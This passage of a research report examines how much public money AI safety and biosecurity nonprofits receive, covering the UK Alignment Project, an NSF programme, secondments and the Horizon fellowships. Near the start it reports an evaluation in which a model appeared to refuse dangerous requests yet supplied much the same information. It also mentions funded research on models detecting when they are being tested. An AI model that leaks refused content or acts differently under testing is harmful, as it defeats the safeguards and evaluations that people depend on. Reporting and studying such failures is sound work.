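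SecureBio's conduct while waiting for the grant is some evidence that the separation works. In April 2026 its AI division published a critical assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On several tests the model appeared to refuse a dangerous request but then gave a closely related answer with much the same information. OpenAI had paid the costs of the assessment, a more direct connection than a grant to another division. One critic of the grant argued that disclosing such payments doesn't make them less of a problem. The head of the Detection division was more worried that companies decide which evaluators get access to their models and on what terms, and favoured a legal requirement for evaluations.

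SecureBio would find it hard to avoid all money connected to the AI industry. The head of Detection estimated that turning down OpenAI's money would have delayed the division's work by about six months. Turning down money from Anthropic employees and Coefficient Giving as well would probably have forced the division to shrink its plans drastically or do work it considered less valuable.

Detection may eventually have a better chance of large public contracts than AI testing, because a government might buy a national early-warning system for pandemics. The OpenAI Foundation's grant is meant to cut the time between collecting a sample and getting a usable result from fourteen days to three. SecureBio hopes this will give governments and philanthropists a clearer idea of what a full-scale system would cost.

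## Research grants from public programmes, and who received them

Most of the public money in the earlier cases paid for work that a government had commissioned. A research grant could better suit a nonprofit that wants to choose its own questions. But the main British and American programmes for this kind of research mix public and private money, and most of the recipients identified below are universities.

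### Who pays for the Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 to fund research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. The project started with over £15 million (DSIT, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, 2025). By February 2026, new backers had brought the total to £27 million (AISI, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*).

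| Type of backer | Names |
|---|---|
| Public bodies | AISI, UK Research and Innovation, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| Companies | OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic |
| Philanthropic funders | Schmidt Sciences, Renaissance Philanthropy, Halcyon Futures, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund |
| Investment funds | Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures |
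| Mixed | Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which has both government and private donors |

Coefficient Giving is not among them. AISI hasn't published a breakdown of the £27 million, but OpenAI disclosed in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant was $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million, which is 21% of the total. Amazon Web Services also offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits at the launch, and it is unclear whether the £27 million includes them.

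These two figures imply that public bodies supplied at most 79% of the total if it excludes the credits, and at most 61% if it includes all of them. The true share is probably lower in both cases, because the other companies and foundations presumably gave something too. There isn't enough published information to calculate a useful lower limit.

Some of the grant money that the AI Security Institute (AISI) describes as its own may also come from these partners. AISI's *About* page says the institute can "mobilize" more than £15 million in grants, which matches the Alignment Project's total at launch. If both figures refer to the same money, AISI's own grant budget is smaller than the page suggests.

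The programme is still large for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. (Transformer disclosed that Open Philanthropy is its main funder.) The Alignment Project's £27 million is about $36 million, three times as much. But the $12 million is one donor's spending in a year, while the £27 million comes from a coalition and funds grants that can last two years, so the figures don't show that the British government now spends more on alignment than Open Philanthropy did.

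### Who signs the grant agreement

The AI Security Institute told applicants in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that each funding agreement would be between the recipient's host organisation and the funder or funders paying. Recipients therefore know who funds them, even when that information isn't public.

The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany, named Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) as the source of its grant. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reported that four Canadian projects get their money through CIFAR. Renaissance Philanthropy helps to administer OpenAI's money. All these recipients belong to a programme run by the British government, but only the ELLIS Institute is known to have a grant from that government.

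A nonprofit like METR, which refuses money from AI companies, could accept a grant funded by DSIT but not one from the same programme funded by OpenAI or Anthropic. METR lists AISI as a funder without naming a programme, so there is no public evidence that it faced this choice.

The separate agreements also affect the public share. A grant from DSIT counts as public money, but one financed by OpenAI or Schmidt Sciences doesn't, even if AISI selected the recipient and announced the award. If several funders pay for one project, only the governments' portion should count. If an organisation's accounts don't separate the portions, the best approach is to calculate the share twice, with and without the grant.

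### How AISI chose the projects

Universities, nonprofits, start-ups and independent researchers anywhere in the world could apply, though some funders would not pay for-profit companies. Project leads needed an employment contract with an eligible organisation. AISI offered to help some independent researchers find such an organisation to hold the money for them.

Applicants first sent a short expression of interest by 10 September 2025. AISI checked their eligibility, finances and legal status, and its researchers then judged the proposals on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to do the work. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101 of them.

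Each shortlisted team had a few weeks to improve its plan and budget with a research sponsor, who was a researcher at the AI Security Institute (AISI). The sponsor could not sit on the panel that assessed the final proposal. A selection board made the final decisions. According to AISI's *How to apply*, each funder could also score applications by its own criteria, so private backers may have had some say in which projects they paid for.

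OpenAI said its grant would not influence the selection process and would only let the programme support more projects that had already been vetted. There is good reason to believe this, because OpenAI announced the grant on the same day the winners were announced, when most of the assessment must have been over.

DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) announced 60 winning projects from eight countries. About 7% of all applicants and nearly 60% of those shortlisted were successful. Most grants were meant to be between £50,000 and £1 million, although the funders could go higher. The £27 million total averages £450,000 per project, or somewhat less if it includes computing credits. At that average, OpenAI's £5.6 million would pay for about 12 projects.

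DSIT promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but it didn't happen. By August the AI Security Institute had changed its plans, and it wrote in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely. It still expected to run other "academic grant programs". If "academic" is meant literally, nonprofits may not be able to apply, although one of the institute's earlier programmes accepted them.

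AISI expected most projects to last about a year, so the cancellation means that a nonprofit that hired two researchers with a grant in early 2026 will soon have to find their salaries elsewhere. Donors also end grants, but a regular funder like Coefficient Giving can renew one without waiting for a new government competition.

### The recipients

AISI's announcement links to a list of all 60 projects but doesn't give totals by type of recipient. Ten can be classified from the announcement and from statements by recipients and other funders.

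| Type of recipient | Projects | Recipients | Amount disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 8 | Stanford (3), Toronto (2), Alberta (2), Yale and MIT jointly (1) | C$165,000 a year for each Canadian project |
| Independent research institute | 1 | ELLIS Institute Tübingen | Full-time work by five researchers for two years |
| Nonprofit that probably has effective altruist origins | 1 | LawZero | None |

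These ten aren't a representative sample, because AISI chose three to illustrate the programme's range and universities are more likely than small nonprofits to issue a press release about a grant. Another 50 projects are still unclassified, so the total number of nonprofits could be much higher than one.

LawZero is the main case for this report. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, founded it to develop Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. The Alignment Project is funding a LawZero project in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The components communicate in ordinary language so that people can inspect their reasoning.

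LawZero started in June 2025 with nearly $30 million from donors including Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Schmidt Sciences. Open Philanthropy and Tallinn have clear ties to effective altruism, and the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, has worked closely with the movement. LawZero therefore probably meets the inclusion rule, but confirming this would require knowing how much each donor gave. A grant at the normal maximum of £1 million would equal less than 5% of LawZero's initial funding, and would count as public income only if a government paid for it.

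The award raises a possible conflict of interest because Bengio sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. The board guides the programme's research focus, and AISI assigned a separate panel to assess applications. AISI had promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage, but it didn't explain in its announcement how it had handled this one. It would have helped to say whether Bengio had stepped aside from any discussion of the application.

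Another adviser, Buck Shlegeris, heads Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy has supported heavily. People from organisations with effective altruist origins can therefore help decide what the programme should study, whether or not their employers receive any of its money.

Among the university researchers, Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and their colleagues at Yale and MIT are using the economics of incentives and information to study how to control AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on a more predictable way to train models. Two more Stanford projects involve the engineering professor Benjamin Van Roy, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. One is a mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system, and the other is a study of what data an AI agent needs to learn people's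 honest preferences.

The four Canadian grants total C$660,000 a year, roughly £360,000. Each is worth about £90,000 a year, well below the programme's average of £450,000 per project. CIFAR guaranteed the grants for one year and may extend them for a second. It advertised a commitment of C$1 million, which is between the one-year and two-year totals. CIFAR didn't explain the figure, but it may include computing resources.

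The grant at the ELLIS Institute funds research into whether AI models can detect when someone is testing them, which is also a concern for Apollo Research and METR. It supports five researchers for two years, so it would be worth £800,000 if each researcher cost £80,000 a year with overheads. Two years is unusually long, since AISI had advised that projects it funded directly should last four to six months.

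### Why the terms suit universities

The Alignment Project's grants cover all eligible costs, including a project's share of rent, administration and shared computer systems, so a nonprofit avoids the shortfall in overheads that a Digital Europe grant can leave. However, the terms are difficult for an organisation without savings.

The funders normally pay a month in arrears, after the recipient has reported on its progress. If a nonprofit had a one-year grant of £450,000, or £37,500 a month, and each payment took two months to arrive, it would need about £75,000 of its own to pay staff in the meantime. Stanford could easily cover that, and METR or FAR.AI could also manage it, but a new nonprofit might have to ask a donor for a bridging gift. AISI could pay one instalment in advance, but only in exceptional circumstances.

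Recipients can't spend the grant on lobbying or on equipment they will mainly use after the project ends. They own what they develop, but must give the Alignment Project a free licence to use it.

A British subsidy rule could also affect organisations that sell AI tests. An applicant that counts as an "enterprise" may be ineligible if it has received more than £315,000 in certain grants over three financial years. The rule doesn't usually apply to charities, but it can cover an organisation that sells services in a competitive market. Epoch AI, which sells research to AI companies, might therefore need legal advice before applying. Apollo Research, now a company, might have to sell shares to one of the private backers instead of seeking a grant.

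Some of the private money may have been intended for universities. Schmidt Sciences described the Alignment Project as offering academic researchers up to $1.3 million per project, although AISI's rules also allowed nonprofits. Schmidt Sciences already supports METR, Epoch AI and FAR.AI directly, so it may have seen the programme as a way to reach people it didn't fund.

AISI has two smaller programmes. Its Systemic Safety Grants supported 20 projects on how AI could disrupt society and infrastructure, offering up to £200,000 for each. One grant went to a University of Oxford team. The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offers universities and nonprofits £50,000 to £200,000, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*. If METR's support from AISI was a single Challenge Fund grant, it was worth at most about 2% of METR's 2024 income.

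### Open Philanthropy's grant to the US government

In 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that mostly funds university research, awarded $10.9 million under a new programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. NSF ran the programme with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. It funded basic research on making AI systems safe, including ways to make them withstand extreme events and to monitor them for unsafe behaviour, according to NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*.

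Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme, which NSF was to pass on to research projects. If all of it went into the first awards, it covered 46% of the $10.9 million total, and taxpayers covered the remaining $5.9 million. If it was spread evenly over two rounds of that size, it covered 23% of each. NSF's announcement described the whole $10.9 million as an NSF investment.

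NSF made 11 awards in the first year, according to the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, where a team won one of them. The average award was therefore about $990,000, of which up to $455,000 could have come from philanthropy. A university would normally record the whole award as federal income because its agreement is with NSF.

NSF's general rules allow American universities and nonprofit research organisations to apply for grants, though NSF can restrict who may apply to a particular programme. No nonprofit with effective altruist origins is known to have won one of the 11 awards. An organisation that Open Philanthropy already funded would have been an odd applicant, because it would have had to apply through a federal process for money that it could request from Open Philanthropy directly.

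Open Philanthropy still had good reasons to use NSF, which already had reviewers, administrators and a relationship with almost every American computer science department, and which added money of its own. Many academics who had never heard of Open Philanthropy would notice an NSF programme. But using NSF also meant giving up some control, since a review panel might prefer a well-designed study of self-driving cars to a riskier project on the advanced AI systems that most concern Open Philanthropy.

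However, the programme did little to replace philanthropy for the nonprofits, because it passed a donor's money through the government to academics. NSF has since archived the call for proposals.

### Smarter Society's evaluation fund

AISI also passed on public money through Smarter Society, the small British firm that ran its fund for outside evaluations from October 2024. The fund was meant to "massively increase" the number of tests AISI could run for dangerous abilities in AI models. Unlike the Alignment Project, it appears to have been mainly for purchases rather than research grants.

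Bids to run the fund closed on 9 October, and DSIT awarded the contract 12 days later. It was worth £2.3 million, though DSIT had allowed for up to £5.3 million, according to Contracts Finder (2025). The work ended on 31 March 2025, and DSIT published the award that October.

The £2.3 million almost certainly includes money for evaluators as well as Smarter Society's fee, since a fee of that size would be more than £400,000 for each month of administration. If Smarter Society kept 10%, it could pass on £2.07 million, enough for nearly nine contracts the size of Rethink Priorities' first one with DSIT.

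None of the recipients has been publicly identified. The fund may have paid for AISI's bounty programme for new evaluations, which opened on 5 November 2024, two weeks after Smarter Society's contract began. The timing and purpose fit, but no published document connects the fund to the programme.

A payment from the fund would be very hard to find in public records. If a nonprofit sold AISI a set of tests for £100,000 through Smarter Society, DSIT's contract notice and spending records would show Smarter Society as the supplier, so a search for the nonprofit's name would find nothing. An American nonprofit's tax return probably wouldn't name the payer either.

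A search for Smarter Society would find the contract but not who received the money. The company's accounts probably wouldn't name the recipients either, because small British companies don't have to publish a list of the people they pay. The best source would be DSIT, which presumably approved the purchases or at least received reports on them. Anyone could use a freedom of information request to ask for each recipient's name and payment, though DSIT might withhold some details on security or commercial grounds.

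There may have been a similar arrangement that winter. According to a notice on Contracts Finder (2025), a second AISI contract ran from 19 December 2024 to 31 March 2025 and was connected with hiring "a series of partners" to develop evaluations. It also involved consulting the AI market, so its purpose may have been to find suppliers that AISI would pay directly.

The Smarter Society contract was worth more than four times as much as Rethink Priorities' capture-the-flag contract, which covered much of the same period. If much of the Smarter Society money went to organisations such as Apollo Research or METR, they earned far more from AISI in early 2025 than the direct contracts show. It could equally have gone to commercial firms and individual researchers. The contract can't explain public income in later years unless DSIT renewed it, and there is no public record of a renewal.

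## Secondments and fellowships: who pays for staff placed in government

Who pays the salary determines whether a secondment adds to a nonprofit's public income or uses up its donors' money. Published information rarely shows who pays for British secondments. In the United States, donors pay for the best-known scheme, the Horizon Fellowship, and critics have accused them of buying influence over AI policy.

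### British secondments

Markus Anderljung, the GovAI researcher who later helped draft the EU's code of practice, worked on secondment in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. According to GovAI, Anderljung was a Senior AI Policy Specialist there and advised on Britain's approach to regulating AI. GovAI's profile doesn't include the dates of the secondment or who paid for it, so the placement could have brought GovAI income or cost it a salary.

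AISI has also been open to secondees. DSIT's *Senior Software Engineer (AI Safety Institute)* (2024) offered a post as either a fixed-term job or a secondment, for 18 to 24 months at £65,000 to £135,000 a year. Almost half of that was an allowance on top of a base salary. A nonprofit that lent AISI an engineer at those rates without reimbursement would spend between £97,500 and £270,000 on salary over the full term. Even the lower figure is more than the £64,000 that SaferAI, a small organisation, received from its British contract.

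Finding out who has lent staff is difficult. Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025) records that when an MP asked DSIT in March 2025 about secondees from the advisory firm Hakluyt, the minister replied that individual business units arrange secondments and hold the data. Some central records exist. A question in Parallel Parliament's *Cabinet Office* (2026) referred to a "secondments data commission" and asked for the names of organisations that had seconded staff into central government since July 2024. Those names wouldn't show who paid for the staff.

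Better information is available about some organisations that lend staff to government but don't have effective altruist origins. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* reported that the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank and consultancy, and the Ellison Institute of Technology had both placed senior staff in DSIT. In one case, the Tony Blair Institute hired the civil servant leading the government's AI programme, then lent them back to do the same job. It also paid for its policy adviser Tom Westgarth to work in DSIT from November 2024, according to openDemocracy (2026).

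In October 2024, the AI company Faculty lent DSIT a mid-level employee for four months. Faculty has won its two largest public contracts, worth £6 million and £4.5 million, since Labour took office that July. Both are with other departments, and there is no evidence that the secondment helped. But a company or nonprofit that hopes for government work has an obvious reason to lend staff cheaply.

DSIT also ran a fellowship for outside experts. It offered the fourth group 12-month part-time secondments in policy teams from autumn 2026, according to its brochure. Computer Weekly reported that in summer 2026 the new government under Andy Burnham decided to disband DSIT and set up a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Because DSIT's separate units kept the secondment records, the reorganisation could make older placements even harder to trace.

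### Cost-sharing under American law

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets American federal agencies exchange staff with universities, state and local governments and some nonprofits. *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, a guide from the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, allows a federal agency to pay all, some or none of the cost of an assignment. The two employers negotiate the split, and the one that benefits more should normally pay more.

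An assignment can last up to two years and can be extended for two more. A federal agency must first certify that the nonprofit is eligible, and other agencies can then rely on that certification. The employee must have worked for the nonprofit in a career position for at least 90 days.

In practice, agencies often pay most of the bill. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined 53 agreements at four departments and agencies. GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) found that the agencies most often reimbursed all or most of the person's salary, benefits and travel or relocation costs. The Energy Department asked lending organizations to cover at least 15% of salary and benefits. They did so in seven of the nine agreements GAO checked, saving the department an average of $33,000 per agreement. NASA set a 10% minimum in 2008 but dropped it in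 2010 because most of the universities it worked with had funding arrangements that didn't let them contribute.

GAO's sample wasn't representative, and many of the lenders were universities, but it suggests that a nonprofit lending an expert to CAISI could reasonably ask to be reimbursed for most of the salary. A nonprofit with generous donors could afford to charge nothing, which might make its staff more attractive to an agency with a tight budget.

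Someone looking only for contracts and research grants could miss these reimbursements, because they come from a staffing agreement. GAO also found that OPM lacked complete and accurate data on how often agencies used the programme.

People on assignment have to follow federal conflict-of-interest laws. They can't take part in a matter in which their home organisation has a financial interest, so a SecureBio scientist on loan to NIST couldn't help decide whether SecureBio should get another order. But a nonprofit's donors may care about a policy without standing to make money from it, and the ban doesn't cover that.

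### The Horizon fellowships

The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with expertise in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in federal agencies, congressional offices and Washington think tanks. Horizon has effective altruist origins, since Open Philanthropy gave it $2.9 million to start, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

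Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* counts $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million of this, or 39%. Another 47% came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money from many donors, so Good Ventures' founders could have given more than 39%.

By the summer of 2025 Horizon had a network of more than 85 fellows and alumni, according to *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a call for applicants. Some went to think tanks such as RAND and the Heritage Foundation rather than government. The Washington Examiner counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, plus others at the White House and the Defense and Commerce departments.

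Horizon pays the fellows and the host directs their work. For the group starting in 2026, Opportunity Desk (2025) listed $113,000 a year for fellows and $75,000 for junior fellows, plus $15,000 towards health care. Horizon raised these amounts for 2027. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists $130,000 for fellows, $78,000 for junior fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows. All fellows also get $17,000 in place of benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington.

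According to Opportunity Desk (2026), Horizon's fellows start receiving full-time pay when their placements begin, so it isn't clear how those at federal agencies meet the Intergovernmental Personnel Act's 90-day rule. Horizon may employ them in some other way beforehand, or the agencies may use a different legal authority.

OPM also tells agencies not to use the programme to help people change careers, or to offer permanent jobs to people on assignment. Horizon presents its fellowship as the start of a career in public service. One fellow worked at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, and was offered the chance to stay in government afterwards. If the placement was under the Act and the offer was for a permanent job at the same agency, the offer went against OPM's guidance.

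### What a year's placement is worth

Suppose a nonprofit with $2 million of other income places one person in a federal agency for a year on Horizon's 2027 terms. Salary and benefits come to $147,000, and training and relocation add $6,000. The table shows three ways to divide the cost, assuming the agency never pays the $6,000.

| Arrangement | Agency pays | Nonprofit pays | Nonprofit's public share |
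|---|---|---|---|
| No reimbursement | $0 | $153,000 | 0% |
| Nonprofit covers 15% of salary and benefits | $124,950 | $28,050 | 5.9% |
| Agency reimburses all salary and benefits | $147,000 | $6,000 | 6.8% |

The person does the same work in all three cases. In the first, donors have in effect given the government $153,000, but the nonprofit's accounts show only an expense. If the nonprofit also had a $150,000 government contract, it would report a public share of 7%, even though it spent more on the government's staff than it received from the government.

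Horizon's published terms match the first row. At 2026 rates, a year's pay and health support for the 15 congressional fellows would cost between $1.35 million and $1.92 million, depending on how many were junior. That is four to six times what NIST had committed to SecureBio by May 2026. In Washington, donors may therefore have spent considerably more on government staffing than the government has paid the nonprofits that test AI.

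### The dispute over donors' influence

Politico reported on the fellowships in October 2023, and *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised its findings for Fortune. Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer was then leading the Senate's work on AI, and the three senators closest to him on the subject each had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licences for AI developers, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

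Critics made two main complaints. One was that the fellows would push Congress to focus on long-term dangers and neglect rules for harms AI was already causing. The other was about competition. The AI researcher Deborah Raji argued that only a few large companies could cope with a licensing system, and that Open Philanthropy favoured licensing because it would entrench firms in its own network.

Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation and dismissed the concern that Open Philanthropy had a say in choosing, training or placing fellows. According to the conservative magazine The New American, he explained that Horizon's founders began the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy and worked that way until they could set up their own legal entity and pay fellows directly. His reply answers the charge of direct control, but the two organisations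 were closely connected at the start, and Horizon continued to rely heavily on Good Ventures' money.

Horizon says in its defence that it takes no policy positions and doesn't select fellows for their ideology. It told the Washington Examiner that its fellows and donors hold a range of political views and that the host organisation decides what a fellow works on. Some fellows have published criticism of the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. The host must also agree to take a fellow, and politicians of both parties have done so.

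Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, described the fellowships as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress" to write rules for itself, and called this a conflict of interest. That description fits the former OpenAI employee better than Horizon as a whole. Horizon's largest known funder is a foundation, and many in the effective altruism movement support export controls that stop American companies selling their best chips to China. But Good Ventures' founders have invested in Anthropic, so they may have a financial interest in AI policy as well as a charitable one.

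The evidence that fellows have changed policy is mostly circumstantial. Senator Jim Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025, after hosting a Horizon fellow. The bill would give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. Banks's office didn't respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape it. Another fellow, placed with the House Foreign Affairs Committee, did work "supporting export controls", according to Horizon's profile. That is direct evidence that a fellow worked on a policy many effective altruists favour, but the committee may have wanted that work done anyway.

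Donors can influence what Congress works on without giving fellows instructions. By paying for experts in AI and biotechnology, but not in housing or pensions, donors make it cheaper for Congress to work on the subjects they care about. Congress does need technical experts, and those experts could also help a sceptical office argue against new rules. But a senator's constituents should be able to find out that an outside organisation pays a member of the senator's staff, and who funds that organisation.

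Lazzaro and the Washington Examiner cite the Intergovernmental Personnel Act as the legal basis for placements in Congress. However, OPM's guidance is about federal agencies, so the congressional fellowships may depend on separate House and Senate rules. Placements have continued despite the criticism. In 2026 Rutgers was advertising Horizon funding for one to two years of work in Congress, executive offices and think tanks, with the next group due to start in 2027.

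### Job changes and relocation grants

Many people have left a nonprofit for a government job. Unlike in a secondment, their old employer neither pays them nor receives anything for their work. Jade Leung, a co-founder of GovAI, led OpenAI's governance team before becoming AISI's chief technology officer, according to The AI Summit London's *Jade Leung*. People also move the other way. GovAI's *John Lidiard* describes a former British official who supported AISI's tests for misuse and now works at GovAI. These moves spread knowledge and personal contacts, but they don't count toward the public share.

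The British government has also helped employers hire from abroad. AI Futures Grants, run by the Department for Business and Trade, offered each organisation up to £100,000, with a limit of £10,000 per recruit, according to the University of Oxford. The money could cover visa fees, the health service charge for migrants, travel and moving costs. The University of Sheffield's *Sheffield awarded prestigious government AI Futures grant* reported an award of £70,000, enough for seven recruits at the maximum rate.

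Apollo Research used the scheme to advertise a six-month job in London. Its advertisement, *EU Policy Researcher*, said candidates might be able to get up to £10,000 towards relocation. The undated advertisement is probably from late 2024, because the work included preparing for the AI summit France hosted in February 2025. The researcher would also work on the EU's code of practice and advise European governments, so British public money could have helped Apollo hire someone to influence European rules.

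The £100,000 maximum would equal less than 4% of Apollo's two Open Philanthropy grants, and the advertisement doesn't prove that Apollo claimed any of it. The scheme reimbursed only relocation costs, so Apollo had to pay the researcher's salary from other funds. Any payment from the scheme might be recorded in Rethink Priorities' accounts, since Apollo was still one of its sponsored projects at the time.

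## The cases compared: how much public money there is and what share of income it forms

Known public awards to the seven main nonprofits total between $6.8 million and $15.2 million, for work that began in 2024 and could run until 2030. Rethink Priorities' July 2025 contract with DSIT makes up more than 40% of either figure.

### The awards side by side

In the table, "committed" means a government agreed to a fixed sum, and "maximum" means a contract ceiling or an advertised estimate. No award is labeled "paid", because none of the records shows what the supplier received, although DSIT presumably paid for the British contracts that have ended. Pounds convert at $1.30 and euros at $1.16.

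| Organisation | Public awards | Years | Yearly value | Latest total income | Public share | Largest known source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | DSIT: £0.84m committed, £5m maximum | From 2024 | $1.1m–$3.3m on the 2025 contract | $20.6m (2024) | About 2% in 2024, perhaps 5–14% since | Foundations and individuals |
| METR | Part of EU Lot 3, €1.8m maximum; AISI support, amount unpublished | Probably three | $0.2m–$0.35m, plus AISI | $13.6m (2024) | 2–3%, plus AISI | Audacious Project |
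| Epoch AI | Part of EU Lot 3; British consultancy, amount unpublished | Probably three | $0.2m–$0.35m, plus British work | $10.3m raised (2025) | 2–3%, plus British work | Coefficient Giving |
| FAR.AI | Part of EU Lot 1, €1.8m maximum; subcontract on Lot 4 | Three | $0.2m–$0.5m | About $10m a year, if its 2025 commitments cover three years | 2–5% | Unpublished |
| SecureBio | NIST: $331,800 committed, $3m maximum; part of EU Lot 1 | From 2025 | $0.4m–$0.6m when both pay | $7.3m (2024) | 6–7%, or 2% with the OpenAI Foundation's grant | OpenAI Foundation |
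| SaferAI | DSIT: £63,543 committed; part of EU Lot 1 | From 2025 | $0.2m–$0.3m when both pay | Unpublished | Unknown | Unpublished |
| Apollo Research | AISI work, amount unpublished | From 2024 | Unknown | Unpublished | Unknown | Open Philanthropy until 2024; investors since |

The rows don't add up to a reliable total because several organisations share each European lot, and Apollo's British work may already be included in Rethink Priorities' figure. The next table counts each contract once.

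| Award | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities' four British contracts | $4.3m | $7.6m |
| European lots | $2.1m | $4.5m |
| SecureBio's NIST agreement | $0.3m | $3.0m |
| SaferAI's British review | $0.1m | $0.1m |
| Total | $6.8m | $15.2m |

The low total uses DSIT's initial estimate of £2.5 million for the July 2025 contract and only the money that NIST has committed. It also includes an assumed half of Lots 1 and 3 for the qualifying organisations, since the European Commission may not order every study and some of the money goes to other subcontractors. The high total uses every maximum, including a separate $3 million ceiling for SecureBio, and adds a quarter of Lot 4 for FAR.AI.

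The amount or recipient of some public money has not been published. If these nonprofits received all £2.3 million of the Smarter Society contract, and METR and LawZero each got £1 million from the British government, the high total would be about $21 million. These assumptions are deliberately generous, but the total still leaves out Epoch AI's British consultancy work, which is probably small.

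### Public money and Coefficient Giving's spending

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

On a yearly basis, the seven nonprofits together would get about $2.1 million to $5.4 million of public money in 2026. The lower figure assumes that DSIT spends £2.5 million on the Rethink Priorities contract over three years. The higher figure assumes that it spends £5 million over two years and that the other buyers also spend their maximums. Coefficient Giving now commits an amount in this range in one or two days.

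Most of Coefficient Giving's money goes to other organisations, and many of its grants last several years. But its latest renewal for Epoch AI alone is $68 million over three years, more than four times the high estimate of public money for all seven nonprofits combined.

Government funding has not been catching up with Coefficient Giving's. The known public income of these organisations in 2024 was about $0.5 million, equal to 0.3% of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety that year. The estimate for 2026 is 0.2% to 0.5%.

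Philanthropy has also begun to outspend the public buyers. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist. The grant is nearly twice AISI's annual funding, though it probably covers several years.

### AISI's other suppliers

The British awards look different beside what DSIT paid other suppliers for similar work. The table lists seven awards with known prices.

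| Supplier | Work | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Smarter Society | Running the fund for outside evaluations | £2,300,000 |
| Mila | International AI Safety Report | £720,000 |
| Pattern Labs | Attacks on AI models, and defences | About £460,000 |
| Deloitte | Chemical and biological tests | £400,000 |
| RAND Europe | Monitoring AI risks to critical infrastructure | £348,959 |
| Faculty | Threat models for AI safeguards | £298,630 |
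| FutureHouse | Biology tests | £235,084 |

Mila was to find and recruit the experts needed for the report (DSIT, *International Resource*, 2025). Faculty was to improve AISI's classification of safeguards and the attacks that defeat them (DSIT, *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner*, 2024). PublicTechnology reported that Pattern Labs would supply a research team and meet an AISI researcher every week.

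The median of these seven awards is £400,000. The median of the five awards to Rethink Priorities and SaferAI is about £233,000, the value of Rethink Priorities' first evaluation contract after DSIT extended it. By that measure, the nonprofits' contracts were, if anything, relatively small. The list is incomplete, so the medians are only a rough guide.

The July 2025 contract is the exception. At its full £5 million, it is worth slightly more than all seven awards in the table combined. DSIT received 18 bids for it, compared with four for Deloitte's contract and two when it hired Prolific, a company that recruits study participants, according to the AI Security Institute's *Human Participant Recruitment and Platform Support* notice. If DSIT had awarded the contract to Rethink Priorities without competition, there would be a good case that it favoured the organisation.

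DSIT awarded three of the nonprofits' five contracts without competition. Together these were worth about £362,000, which is 6% of the five contracts' maximum value, or 11% if DSIT spends only £2.5 million on the largest. FutureHouse also got its contract without competition, so DSIT's early direct awards weren't limited to organisations with effective altruist origins.

Rethink Priorities is therefore an unusually successful supplier to AISI, while SaferAI is a marginal one. Neither accounts for much of AISI's £66 million budget, since even £2.5 million a year would be less than 4% of it.

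These nonprofits are minor suppliers in the United States. SecureBio is one of five suppliers on its agreement. When HigherGov recorded Analygence's order for cyber tests, NIST had committed $813,700 to it, about two and a half times SecureBio's order. The nonprofits have done best in Europe, where they won the lots on biological and similar weapons and on loss of control, worth 40% of the tender's advertised value.

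### Three meanings of diversification

Public money has diversified these organisations' funding mainly by adding new funders. It has done much less to increase the share of income that comes from new sources or to make the organisations able to survive without their largest donor.

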